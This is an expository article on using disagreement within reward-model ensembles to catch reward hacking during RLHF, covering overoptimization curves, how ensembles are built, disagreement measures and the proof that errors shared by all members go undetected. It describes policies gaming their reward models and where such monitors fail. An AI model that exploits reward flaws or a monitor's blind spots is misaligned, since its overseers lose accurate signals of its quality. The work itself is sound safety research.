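# Using disagreement in a reward-model ensemble to monitor training, stop it early and choose new preference queries

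## Reward models, overoptimization and two ways to use disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for success. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to predict those comparisons. They then train the AI model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only an approximation built from a finite number of labels, so a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find outputs that score well but are bad, a failure known as reward hacking. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. When its members score the same output differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Developers can measure the spread in scores, called the disagreement, without collecting more human labels. They can subtract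 it from the reward, or keep it out of the reward and use it to raise an alarm, halt a run or pick the next pairs for people to label.

Choosing new preference queries is the oldest of these uses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted several reward predictors and rewarded the policy with the average of the normalized predictions. They used the variance across predictors only to choose queries, sending people the pairs of clips on which the predictors varied most. They called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

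### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A labeler sees a prompt and two language-model responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chatbots. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The labeler preferred the second response. A reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. Developers usually make it by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small head that outputs this number.

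The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Given n labeled pairs, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, training minimizes

loss(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

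The loss is large when the rejected response has a much higher score, and each training step on such a pair pushes the two scores toward the labeler's order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons therefore identify only relative rewards. This hardly matters with one reward model, but it matters in an ensemble because two members can predict identical preferences and still assign different raw scores.

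### Training the policy, and the KL penalty

The policy π starts as a copy of a model π₀ that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and τ sets the strength of the second term. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero while the two policies coincide and grows as the trained policy puts probability on responses that the starting policy would seldom have produced. Strictly it is no distance, since swapping π and π₀ changes its value, but it serves as a measure of how far training has moved from the start, in units called nats. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy in small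 steps.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler procedure that draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without changing the policy's weights. By convention, its distance from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The KL penalty limits reward hacking by keeping the policy close to its starting point. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, it does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers also want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever they can be confident of a gain, but the penalty applies whether the move leads to a better answer or to a flaw in the reward model.

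### The curve that rises and falls

Measuring when optimization against a reward model goes too far would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

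The gold score first rose and then fell. Training past that turning point is overoptimization: the proxy reward goes on climbing while the true reward declines. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with α and β fitted separately for each method and varying with the reward model. Roughly, α is the rate of early gain and β the rate at which errors eat it away. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. (The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, and they do not expect it to hold there.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β); one caption in the paper prints the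 first expression as the height. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1).

None of this helps a developer who has only the proxy. To find α and β one must fit them to gold scores, and in a real project the gold scores are human judgments that nobody has collected. The proxy score itself kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, well beyond the gold peak, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. One of their sample prompts is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, at 0.90 and −0.34. From the proxy's side that looks like a large improvement. (Single prompts are erratic: at n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, with the highest proxy score of all and a respectable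 gold score of 0.55.)

A developer also cannot simply stop at a fixed KL, because the peak shifts with the size of the reward model and the amount of data, and reinforcement learning reaches the same point at a much higher KL than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL. It only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

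Later experimenters reused the gold-and-proxy design, and most of the evidence on ensembles has come from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and studied the effect of more data. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold gain grew very slowly, about as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Based on their theory, they recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of that number. This is useful guidance on scaling, but they still located each peak from gold scores, and they tested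 best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses rather than policy training.

This design uses a gold model in place of human labelers, so it leaves out any difference between what labelers mark and what people want. It can therefore understate overoptimization.

### Why one reward model is not enough to see the error

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every labeled comparison, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly by rewarding length. The policy will then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Random noise alone would not cause the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise (normally distributed, or small), the true reward would still rise with the proxy, but more slowly.

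Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons, though, and they can make different errors. Each ensemble member is one such rule, produced by a particular random initialization and data order. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five fine-tuning runs on each. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest of these models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a validation score would hardly separate them. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

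In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) also found that ten reward models trained with identical data and settings gave widely different scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to small preference datasets and the randomness of brief training. Some of it may be harmless, because a raw score includes an arbitrary constant that comparisons do not fix. That constant cannot affect the choices in the summary experiment, because adding it to every response's score does not change which response wins.

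A single reward model gives an unfamiliar output one score, with no indication that the score is a guess. An ensemble gives it several scores, and their spread shows how much the preference labels leave the score undetermined, at least among the scoring rules that this training method produces.

The spread should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If every labeled answer is under 200 words and the policy begins to write 1,000-word answers, one member may keep scoring longer answers higher while another may not, and some labels on long answers would resolve the disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. Two human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons, and if two summaries are about equally good, more labels will only confirm that opinion is split. With plenty of data, the members should agree on a prediction near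 50% for such a pair, but with less data the spread reflects both kinds of uncertainty. When Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) deliberately mislabeled a quarter of their comparisons in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the variance among members was much higher from the start of policy training.

### Penalty and trigger

A penalty puts disagreement into the reward, so that the policy trains to avoid it. Coste and colleagues tested two versions on ensembles of five. Write Rᵢ(x, y) for the score from member i, k for the number of members and R̄ for their mean. The worst-case objective gives the policy the lowest score in the ensemble,

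R(x, y) = minᵢ Rᵢ(x, y),

and the variance-penalized objective takes the mean and subtracts the variance with a weight λ:

R(x, y) = R̄(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(x, y) − R̄(x, y))².

With best-of-n, neither objective led to overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples. With the mislabeled data, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models (the figure in the abstract is 70%). With PPO, both objectives reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without a notable loss of performance.

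A trigger is a rule that acts when disagreement passes a threshold, without changing the reward. Suppose five members score a response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.0, while all five give a rival response 1.0. The first response has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of about 1.44. It wins under the plain mean (1.4 to 1.0) but loses under the worst-case rule (−1.0 to 1.0) and under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (0.68 to 1.0). With a trigger, it still wins and the policy still moves toward it, but the variance goes into a record that a person or a program checks.

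So a trigger gives weaker protection during training, because the policy can keep learning from a faulty score until the trigger fires. Averaging the scores offers little protection in the meantime. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the average verdict of four evaluator models kept gaining reward while its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell.

An advantage of using disagreement as a trigger is that false alarms don't train the policy to avoid good outputs. High disagreement marks an output as unfamiliar, but unfamiliar outputs can be good. The variance penalty lowers the reward for all of them, weighted by a coefficient λ that someone has to choose, so the policy learns to avoid them. A false alarm from the trigger instead takes up a person's time or stops a run too early. The policy also isn't trained to reduce the measured disagreement,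 which may stop being a good warning sign if it is optimized directly.

The three uses of disagreement as a trigger have different requirements. For an alarm, disagreement has to rise early enough for someone to inspect the outputs. Stopping a run also requires disagreement to indicate roughly where the gold score peaks, so that developers can keep a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from near that point. Researchers have tested early stopping far less than query selection, which chooses the pairs that go to human labelers. Query selection favors the high-disagreement outputs that the penalty steers the policy away from, because labels on them should teach the reward models most. The reward doesn't change until developers refit the models to the new labels.

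All of these uses, and the penalty, depend on the members making different errors. An error that every member shares produces no disagreement, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that it cannot be detected from the members' scores alone.

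## Building the ensemble and computing disagreement

If a developer trained one reward model five times with the same labels, data order and random seed, the five members would be identical and never disagree, so something has to differ between the runs. That difference should still let every member fit the labels well, so that the members disagree only where the labels don't determine the score.

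### Where the differences come from

The simplest way to vary the members is to change the fine-tuning seed. The developer copies the pretrained language model once per member, gives each copy a new, randomly initialized output layer, and fine-tunes the whole copy on the same comparisons in a different random order. Each member requires one full reward-model training run. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that different seeds were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions. But their networks scored the movements of simulated robots and did not start from a pretrained language model. Copies of one language model initially differ only in the output layer, which is a tiny part of the network.

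Training each member on a different sample of the data takes almost no extra work. In the standard bootstrap, the developer draws n comparisons with replacement from the n available for each member, so each member's sample leaves out about 37% of them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, instead flipped a coin for each comparison and member to decide whether the comparison would count double or not at all. They found no significant gain over only giving each member a new output layer. Resampling also has the drawback that each member learns from fewer distinct labels.

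Neither method changes what the members share from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues varied pretraining itself, with five runs at each of three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seeds controlled both the starting weights and the sample of text. They describe these ensembles as expensive to train but more diverse. They also released all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers can build such an ensemble at these sizes with only fine-tuning. The developer of a much larger model would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive step, several times.

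Members can also come from different model families. Afrin and Shihab ran one of their tests on five models from three families. If the reward models are already public, this takes no training, although the developer still has to run every one. But the disagreement becomes harder to interpret. If one model learned from people who liked brief answers and another from people who liked thorough ones, the two will disagree about a long answer no matter how many labels each was trained on.

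### Sharing one network to save memory

Reward models are usually as large as language models, so memory is often the tighter limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compare three designs by the number of parameters they need. With M for the main network, L for an output head, A for an adapter and k for the number of members, they are

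separate models: k(M + L)

one shared network with k heads: M + kL

one shared network with k heads and k adapters: M + kL + kA.

An adapter is a small trainable correction to the network's weights. Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which builds each adapter from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

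Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give actual costs for a shared network of about 2 billion parameters. They first trained one complete reward model, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. Then they froze the network, attached nine more heads and trained only the ten heads, which took another 7 hours. Ten complete runs would have taken about 510 hours. The shared model occupies 9.34 GB on disk, against roughly 90 GB for ten separate ones, and the ten heads have only 20,480 parameters between them. (Banerjee and colleagues credit freezing with a sevenfold saving in time, but the second stage also ran for half as many steps. Per step, the saving is about 3.6-fold.)

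Sharing a frozen network also makes the heads less diverse. All ten compute their scores from the same 2,048 numbers that the network produces for each response. If the network maps a sound answer and a subtly wrong one to nearly the same numbers, all ten heads will score them nearly alike. The training loss for a linear head on a frozen network is also convex, so different seeds cannot lead to different local minima. Where the comparisons determine a head's weights, enough training brings all ten heads to the same values. The remaining differences come from parts of the random starting weights that the comparisons don't affect, or from stopping the heads' training before they converge.

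Adapters let the ensemble members differ more. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone performed poorly because the underlying network had not been trained to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole network with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained an adapter and a head for each member on another. In best-of-n sampling, this ensemble did as well as three separate models.

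In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained the shared network together with its heads instead of freezing it. They used three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and rewarded the policy with the lowest of the three scores. The policy reached about the same gold reward as one trained against three separate reward models, although the multi-head model needed one training epoch and each separate model had three.

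Both results concern the quality of the combined reward. A trigger depends only on the spread, and neither result shows that the spread among heads or adapters is as informative as the spread among separate models.

A single network can also produce many scores without a fixed set of heads. Shin and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random part of the last layer on each pass, so repeated passes give different scores. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network, a model designed to represent the uncertainty in its predictions, to choose which responses to compare.

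Memory is less of an obstacle for a trigger than for a penalty. A penalty needs every member's score before each policy update, and Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with separate models because it would have meant loading several at once. With a trigger, the policy can train on one reward model while the developer saves a sample of the policy's outputs and scores them later, loading one member at a time. This delays the alarm by the time the scoring takes.

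### Disagreement on one output

For a single response, the usual measure is the variance of the members' rewards, (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(x, y) − R̄(x, y))², which is the same quantity that the variance penalty subtracts. Some researchers, including Banerjee and colleagues, divide by k − 1. With four members, this makes the result a third larger, so a threshold chosen with one divisor can't be used unchanged with the other.

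The variance of the scores is a rough estimate when the ensemble has few members. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the developer divides the sum of squared deviations by k − 1, where k is the number of members, the estimate's standard error is √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance. That is 71% of the true variance for five members and 47% for ten. Averaging the variance over many outputs reduces this error only partly, because the same few members score all of them.

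### Disagreement on a pair

The other common measures need two responses to the same prompt. They start from each member's predicted probability that a person would prefer the first:

pᵢ = σ(Rᵢ(x, y₁) − Rᵢ(x, y₂)), with mean p̄.

Gleave and Irving used the variance of these probabilities,

(1/k) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

which can range from 0 to 0.25. Shin and colleagues counted votes instead. If a fraction p of the members prefer the first response, the vote split is

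p(1 − p),

which also peaks at 0.25. Counting votes throws away confidence, so 0.51 against 0.49 counts as much as 0.99 against 0.01. The measure is also coarse. With three members it can only be 0 or 2/9, which leaves large numbers of candidate pairs tied.

Mutual information measures how much a label is expected to reveal about which member is right. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used it to pick the example whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, a rule they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Computing that reduction directly requires updating the model for every candidate and every possible label, then measuring the uncertainty over a great many parameters. But mutual information is symmetric, so one can instead compute how much the parameters reveal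 about the label, which is easy because the label has only two possible values.

The uncertainty of a two-way outcome with probability p is its entropy,

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, at 50%. With the ensemble members standing in for the possible settings of the parameters, the mutual information is

I = h(p̄) − (1/k) Σᵢ h(pᵢ).

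The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if someone revealed which member was right, so it estimates the aleatoric part. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write the same quantity in a different form for an ensemble that learns what a person wants from a robot arm:

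I = (1/k) Σᵢ [pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/p̄) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄))].

Disagreement is the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. The base-2 logarithm gives disagreement in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

### A worked example with four members

Suppose four members all predict 0.5 for one pair of responses, and predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 for another. The mean prediction is 0.5 for both pairs. For the first pair, the variance is zero, and so is the mutual information, since every member's entropy equals the entropy of the mean. For the second pair, each prediction lies 0.4 from the mean, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The entropy of the mean is 0.693 nats and each member's entropy is 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.37 nats.

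To see what this number means, suppose a labeler prefers the first response in the second pair. If all four members started with equal weight, Bayes' rule gives the two that predicted 0.9 a combined weight of 90%, up from 50%. The entropy of that split falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, a drop of 0.37. A label on the first pair would leave the weights unchanged, because every member gave it the same probability.

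Only the second pair therefore shows epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels can reduce. If people are evenly split on that pair too, neither group of members is right, and more labels will bring all four predictions to 0.5.

A rule based on total uncertainty alone, h(p̄), would score both pairs at 0.69 nats. Houlsby and colleagues warn that such rules can keep selecting examples near the decision boundary or with noisy labels, even when the model is already confident about how noisy the labels are.

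The three pair measures can also rank the same candidates differently:

| Members' predictions | Variance | Vote split | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01, 0.11, 0.01, 0.11 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.026 |

The vote split in the first row counts a tie as a vote against the first response, following Shin and colleagues. In the third row, the members nearly agree that the pair is a toss-up, yet the vote split is at its maximum. A developer who selected queries by vote split could spend much of the labeling budget on pairs of equally good answers. The last two rows have the same variance, but the mutual information is five times as large in the last, because going from 1% to 11% multiplies the odds by much more than going from 45% to 55%. For small disagreements,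 mutual information is roughly the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄).

All three measures are small when the members agree on the winner but not on the margin. If one member gives the first response a lead of 6 and another a lead of 12, both predict a probability above 99%, so the variance of the probabilities is close to zero, while the variance of the leads is 9. This does no harm when choosing queries, because a label would almost certainly confirm the winner. The variance of the leads may be more useful for an alarm, because the policy trains on the size of the reward.

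### Putting the members on one scale

Raw reward variance can be large even when the ensemble members agree on every preference. Suppose member A scores three answers to a prompt 1, 2 and 3, while member B scores them 6, 7 and 8. Both members give the same score difference for every pair of answers, so they predict identical preference probabilities, and every disagreement measure computed on pairs is zero. Yet the reward variance is 6.25 for each answer, entirely because B's scores are 5 higher than A's, a constant offset that preference comparisons do not determine.

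Banerjee and colleagues found this pattern in their ten heads. For each example in RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, they computed the variance of the preferred response's reward and the variance of its lead over the rejected response. These averaged 4.71 and 0.09 on reasoning questions, and 4.22 and 2.37 on ordinary chat. The heads agree almost completely on which reasoning answer is better, even though the variance of the reward alone makes them seem to disagree slightly more about reasoning than about chat.

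A likely reason is the training rule, which changes a linear head's weights at each step in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. Anything the responses have in common, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out. The weights on those shared features therefore stay close to their random starting values and add a different constant to each head's scores.

The usual remedy is to normalize each member's scores. Christiano and colleagues did this with their three predictors before averaging them. In the version that Afrin and Shihab describe, the developer replaces Rᵢ with

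(Rᵢ − μᵢ)/τᵢ,

where μᵢ and τᵢ are the member's offset and scale, typically the mean and standard deviation of its scores on a held-out set. Afrin and Shihab keep this set separate from the data used for training, search and final evaluation. In the example above, subtracting A's mean of 2 and B's mean of 7 removes the false disagreement. For monitoring, μᵢ and τᵢ should stay fixed during the run. If the developer recalculated them from the policy's latest outputs, the normalization could cancel the very change that the alarm is meant to detect.

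Subtracting one μᵢ per member doesn't remove the constant if it varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt A again scores the answers 1, 2 and 3, while B scores them −4, −3 and −2. Over all six answers both members have a mean of 2, so subtracting it leaves the offsets in place. Before normalization, both members gave the best answer to each prompt an 88% chance of beating the worst. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.82 for A and 5.07 for B, changes that chance to 92% for A and 60% for B, which creates disagreement about preferences where there was none.

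Pair measures should use the original scores when every member was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because a lead of 1 then means the same thing for all of them, a 73% predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Normalization is more useful when the members' scores have no common meaning, as with models from different families. Afrin and Shihab show that even then, average disagreement includes a term for prompt-specific offsets, which calibrating each member once does not necessarily remove.

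Eisenstein and colleagues address the constant during training. They add a small penalty to the loss,

η · (1/n) Σⱼ (r(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) + r(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. For any given lead, the penalty is smallest when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero, so all members learn to center each labeled pair in the same place. This makes scores more comparable across members but not across prompts, because a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones both end up centered on zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, for toxicity or factual accuracy, do not have a free constant and need no such penalty. Mehta and Losey instead limit the reward at each step of a robot's movement to between −1 and 1, which restricts the size of an offset without removing it.

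A developer who wants to monitor single outputs can also turn each one into a pair. Every member scores the new output and a reference response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting policy, and the alarm uses the variance of the score difference across members. Subtracting cancels each member's constant for that prompt exactly. The members' disagreement about the reference response also affects the variance, so it helps to average over several references for each prompt.

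## Which reward errors disagreement reveals and which it misses

Putting the members' scores on one scale removes disagreement caused only by differences in scale, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. If every member scores a response two points too high because it sounds confident, the spread between their scores stays the same.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models and found that they share some biases but differ in others. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed an admission of uncertainty. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An ensemble of these five models would therefore disagree about many long answers and mostly agree about confident ones.

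Other biases are only partly shared. Fein and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. All five models then chose the suggested answer in some cases, but the rate ranged from 24% to 63% across models. Because the rates differ so much, some models must often reject a suggestion that others accept, and the ensemble disagrees on those questions.

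### Splitting the error in two

In a preprint from August 2026, Afrin and Shihab work out how much of an ensemble's error the spread can show. They write member j's normalized score as the true quality q, plus an offset that is fixed for each prompt, plus an error that depends on the response:

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y).

The offset is the average error for the prompt, so the eⱼ average to zero over the responses being compared. Only the eⱼ can change which response scores highest.

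In the simplest case eⱼ = c + uⱼ, where c is the shared error and uⱼ is the member's own, and all of these are independent. If each eⱼ has variance σ², the correlation ρ between two members' errors is the shared fraction, Var(c)/σ². With J members (k in the earlier formulas), the error of the ensemble mean, ē, is the sum of the eⱼ divided by J. The variance of that sum contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, so

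Var(ē) = (1/J²) · [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Disagreement D is again the variance of the members' scores. The true quality cancels, and so do the offsets if they are equal across members. What remains is the average of the eⱼ² minus ē², which has the expected value

E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The two quantities always add up to σ². If the members' individual errors stay the same size, any drop in disagreement means an equal rise in the error variance of the mean. For four members and σ² = 1:

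| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

From the first row to the last, disagreement falls by a factor of ten, while the error that a policy can exploit grows by a factor of 3.7. An alarm with a disagreement threshold of 0.5 would go off only for the first of these two ensembles, even though the last has the larger error. Adding members hardly helps when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.9, increasing the ensemble to a hundred members reduces the variance only from 0.925 to 0.901.

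The table compares ensembles whose members are equally inaccurate. Within one training run, every member may become less accurate as the policy moves toward unfamiliar outputs. If ρ stays constant, disagreement grows in proportion to the error of the mean, and an alarm based on disagreement works. The alarm fails when only the shared error grows. For example, if the variance of the members' own errors stays at 0.1 while the variance of the shared error rises from 0.1 to 2, the error variance of the mean rises from 0.125 to 2.025, but expected disagreement stays at 0.075.

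### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A more elaborate statistic would not solve this problem, as Afrin and Shihab prove with a substitution. They take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, replace the true quality q with q + h, and replace every member's error eⱼ with eⱼ − h. The two changes cancel, so every member's scores stay the same, but the error of the ensemble mean changes from ē to ē − h.

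Suppose four members score a response 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Its true quality could be 3, with errors of at most 0.1, or it could be 1, with every member about 2 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. This holds for any number of members and unlabeled responses.

The proof allows the shared error to take any form, but correct assumptions about that form can make it possible to separate the error from quality. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a method for combining judges' scores that treats each score as a mixture of hidden quality and shared confounding factors. If the scores have that structure, CARE can recover the quality without labels.

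### What an outside anchor adds

An anchor is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. It can be human labels or an exact checker, such as a program that compares a final math answer with the known solution. Subtracting the anchor from each member's score leaves that member's error, including the part it shares with the other members.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) shows that disagreement can miss errors that models share, although it studied language models that simulate survey respondents, not reward models. Six models estimated how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions, and Zerhoudi compared the estimates with real survey results. All six models shared 58% of the error variance. Zerhoudi then measured the average error for each answer option in seven of the countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the mean error in those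 five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points but left the disagreement scores unchanged, because the correction shifted every model's estimate by the same amount.

Noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. If the anchor equals the true quality plus random noise η with variance τ², each member's measured error becomes eⱼ − η. Because η is the same for every member, it raises the measured variance of the mean by τ² and leaves disagreement unchanged. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625, an anchor with a noise variance of 1 produced an estimate of 1.626.

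An anchor can also hide an error it shares with the ensemble members. If the anchor is a larger reward model that overrates confident answers by the same amount as the members do, subtracting its score removes that error from the measurement and makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is.

Using two anchors can correct for random noise. The developer measures the members' errors once against each anchor, then takes the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Noise that affects only one anchor drops out of the covariance. In the same simulation, this method gave between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level. The method requires the two anchors' errors to be independent of each other and of the members' errors, which is hard to arrange with learned models. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank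 correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model was therefore a poor guide on the open-ended prompts, where no checker could show which. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, as an exact checker and a reward model do.

Anchors also need a lot of data to guarantee a limit on error. Afrin and Shihab tried to compute such a limit for the selected answer, using pairs of answers to 80 math problems. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and number of candidates, their limit was no tighter than the one already set by the range of the scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

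### How searching for high scores magnifies the error

Policy training and best-of-n sampling both favor responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage when a developer draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

b̄ + √(2v log K),

where b̄ is the members' average offset for the prompt and v describes the spread of the ensemble mean's error. If the errors are normally distributed, v is simply Var(ē). The winner also falls short of the best candidate's true quality by at most 2√(2v log K) on average. The offset drops out of this second bound.

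The square root of the logarithm appears because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, and the expected maximum grows no faster than this when large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution. For the four-member ensemble in the table, with no offset and K = 16, the first bound is 1.18 at ρ = 0 and 2.26 at ρ = 0.9. Raising K to 1,000 at ρ = 0 increases the bound only to 1.86, so by this measure highly correlated errors do more harm than sixty times as much search.

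The bounds depend on strong assumptions:

- The errors must average zero over the candidates, and large errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution. Measuring the variance does not establish this.
- If the search reacts to earlier scores, both conditions must still hold given everything the search has already seen. Policy training can easily break them, because it moves toward outputs that the members overrate. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not extend the guarantee to unrestricted policy training.

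The overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured are another reason for doubt. In their best-of-n formula, the gold score contains a −d² term, while the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. The gap between the two scores therefore grows about as fast as log K, and if that continued, it would eventually exceed any bound proportional to √(log K). So large errors in those reward models seem to be more common than the theorem allows.

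Searching for high-scoring responses also changes the mixture of errors. With four members, normally distributed errors and ρ = 0.5, half of each member's error variance is shared, but the shared part makes up 80% of the error variance of the mean. When an error in the mean makes a response win, that error is therefore usually a shared one. In this model, the mean score is independent of the disagreement, so picking the highest mean does not raise expected disagreement. If a policy trains on the mean, a disagreement alarm therefore depends on unfamiliar outputs having larger member-specific errors. If the policy trains on only one member, the search also selects responses that this member overrates because of its own errors. The other members do not share those errors, so disagreement rises.

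### How much error real models share

The correlation ρ determines how many independent members an ensemble is worth. Its effective size is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

the number of members with uncorrelated errors whose average would have the same error variance. However many members the developer adds, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

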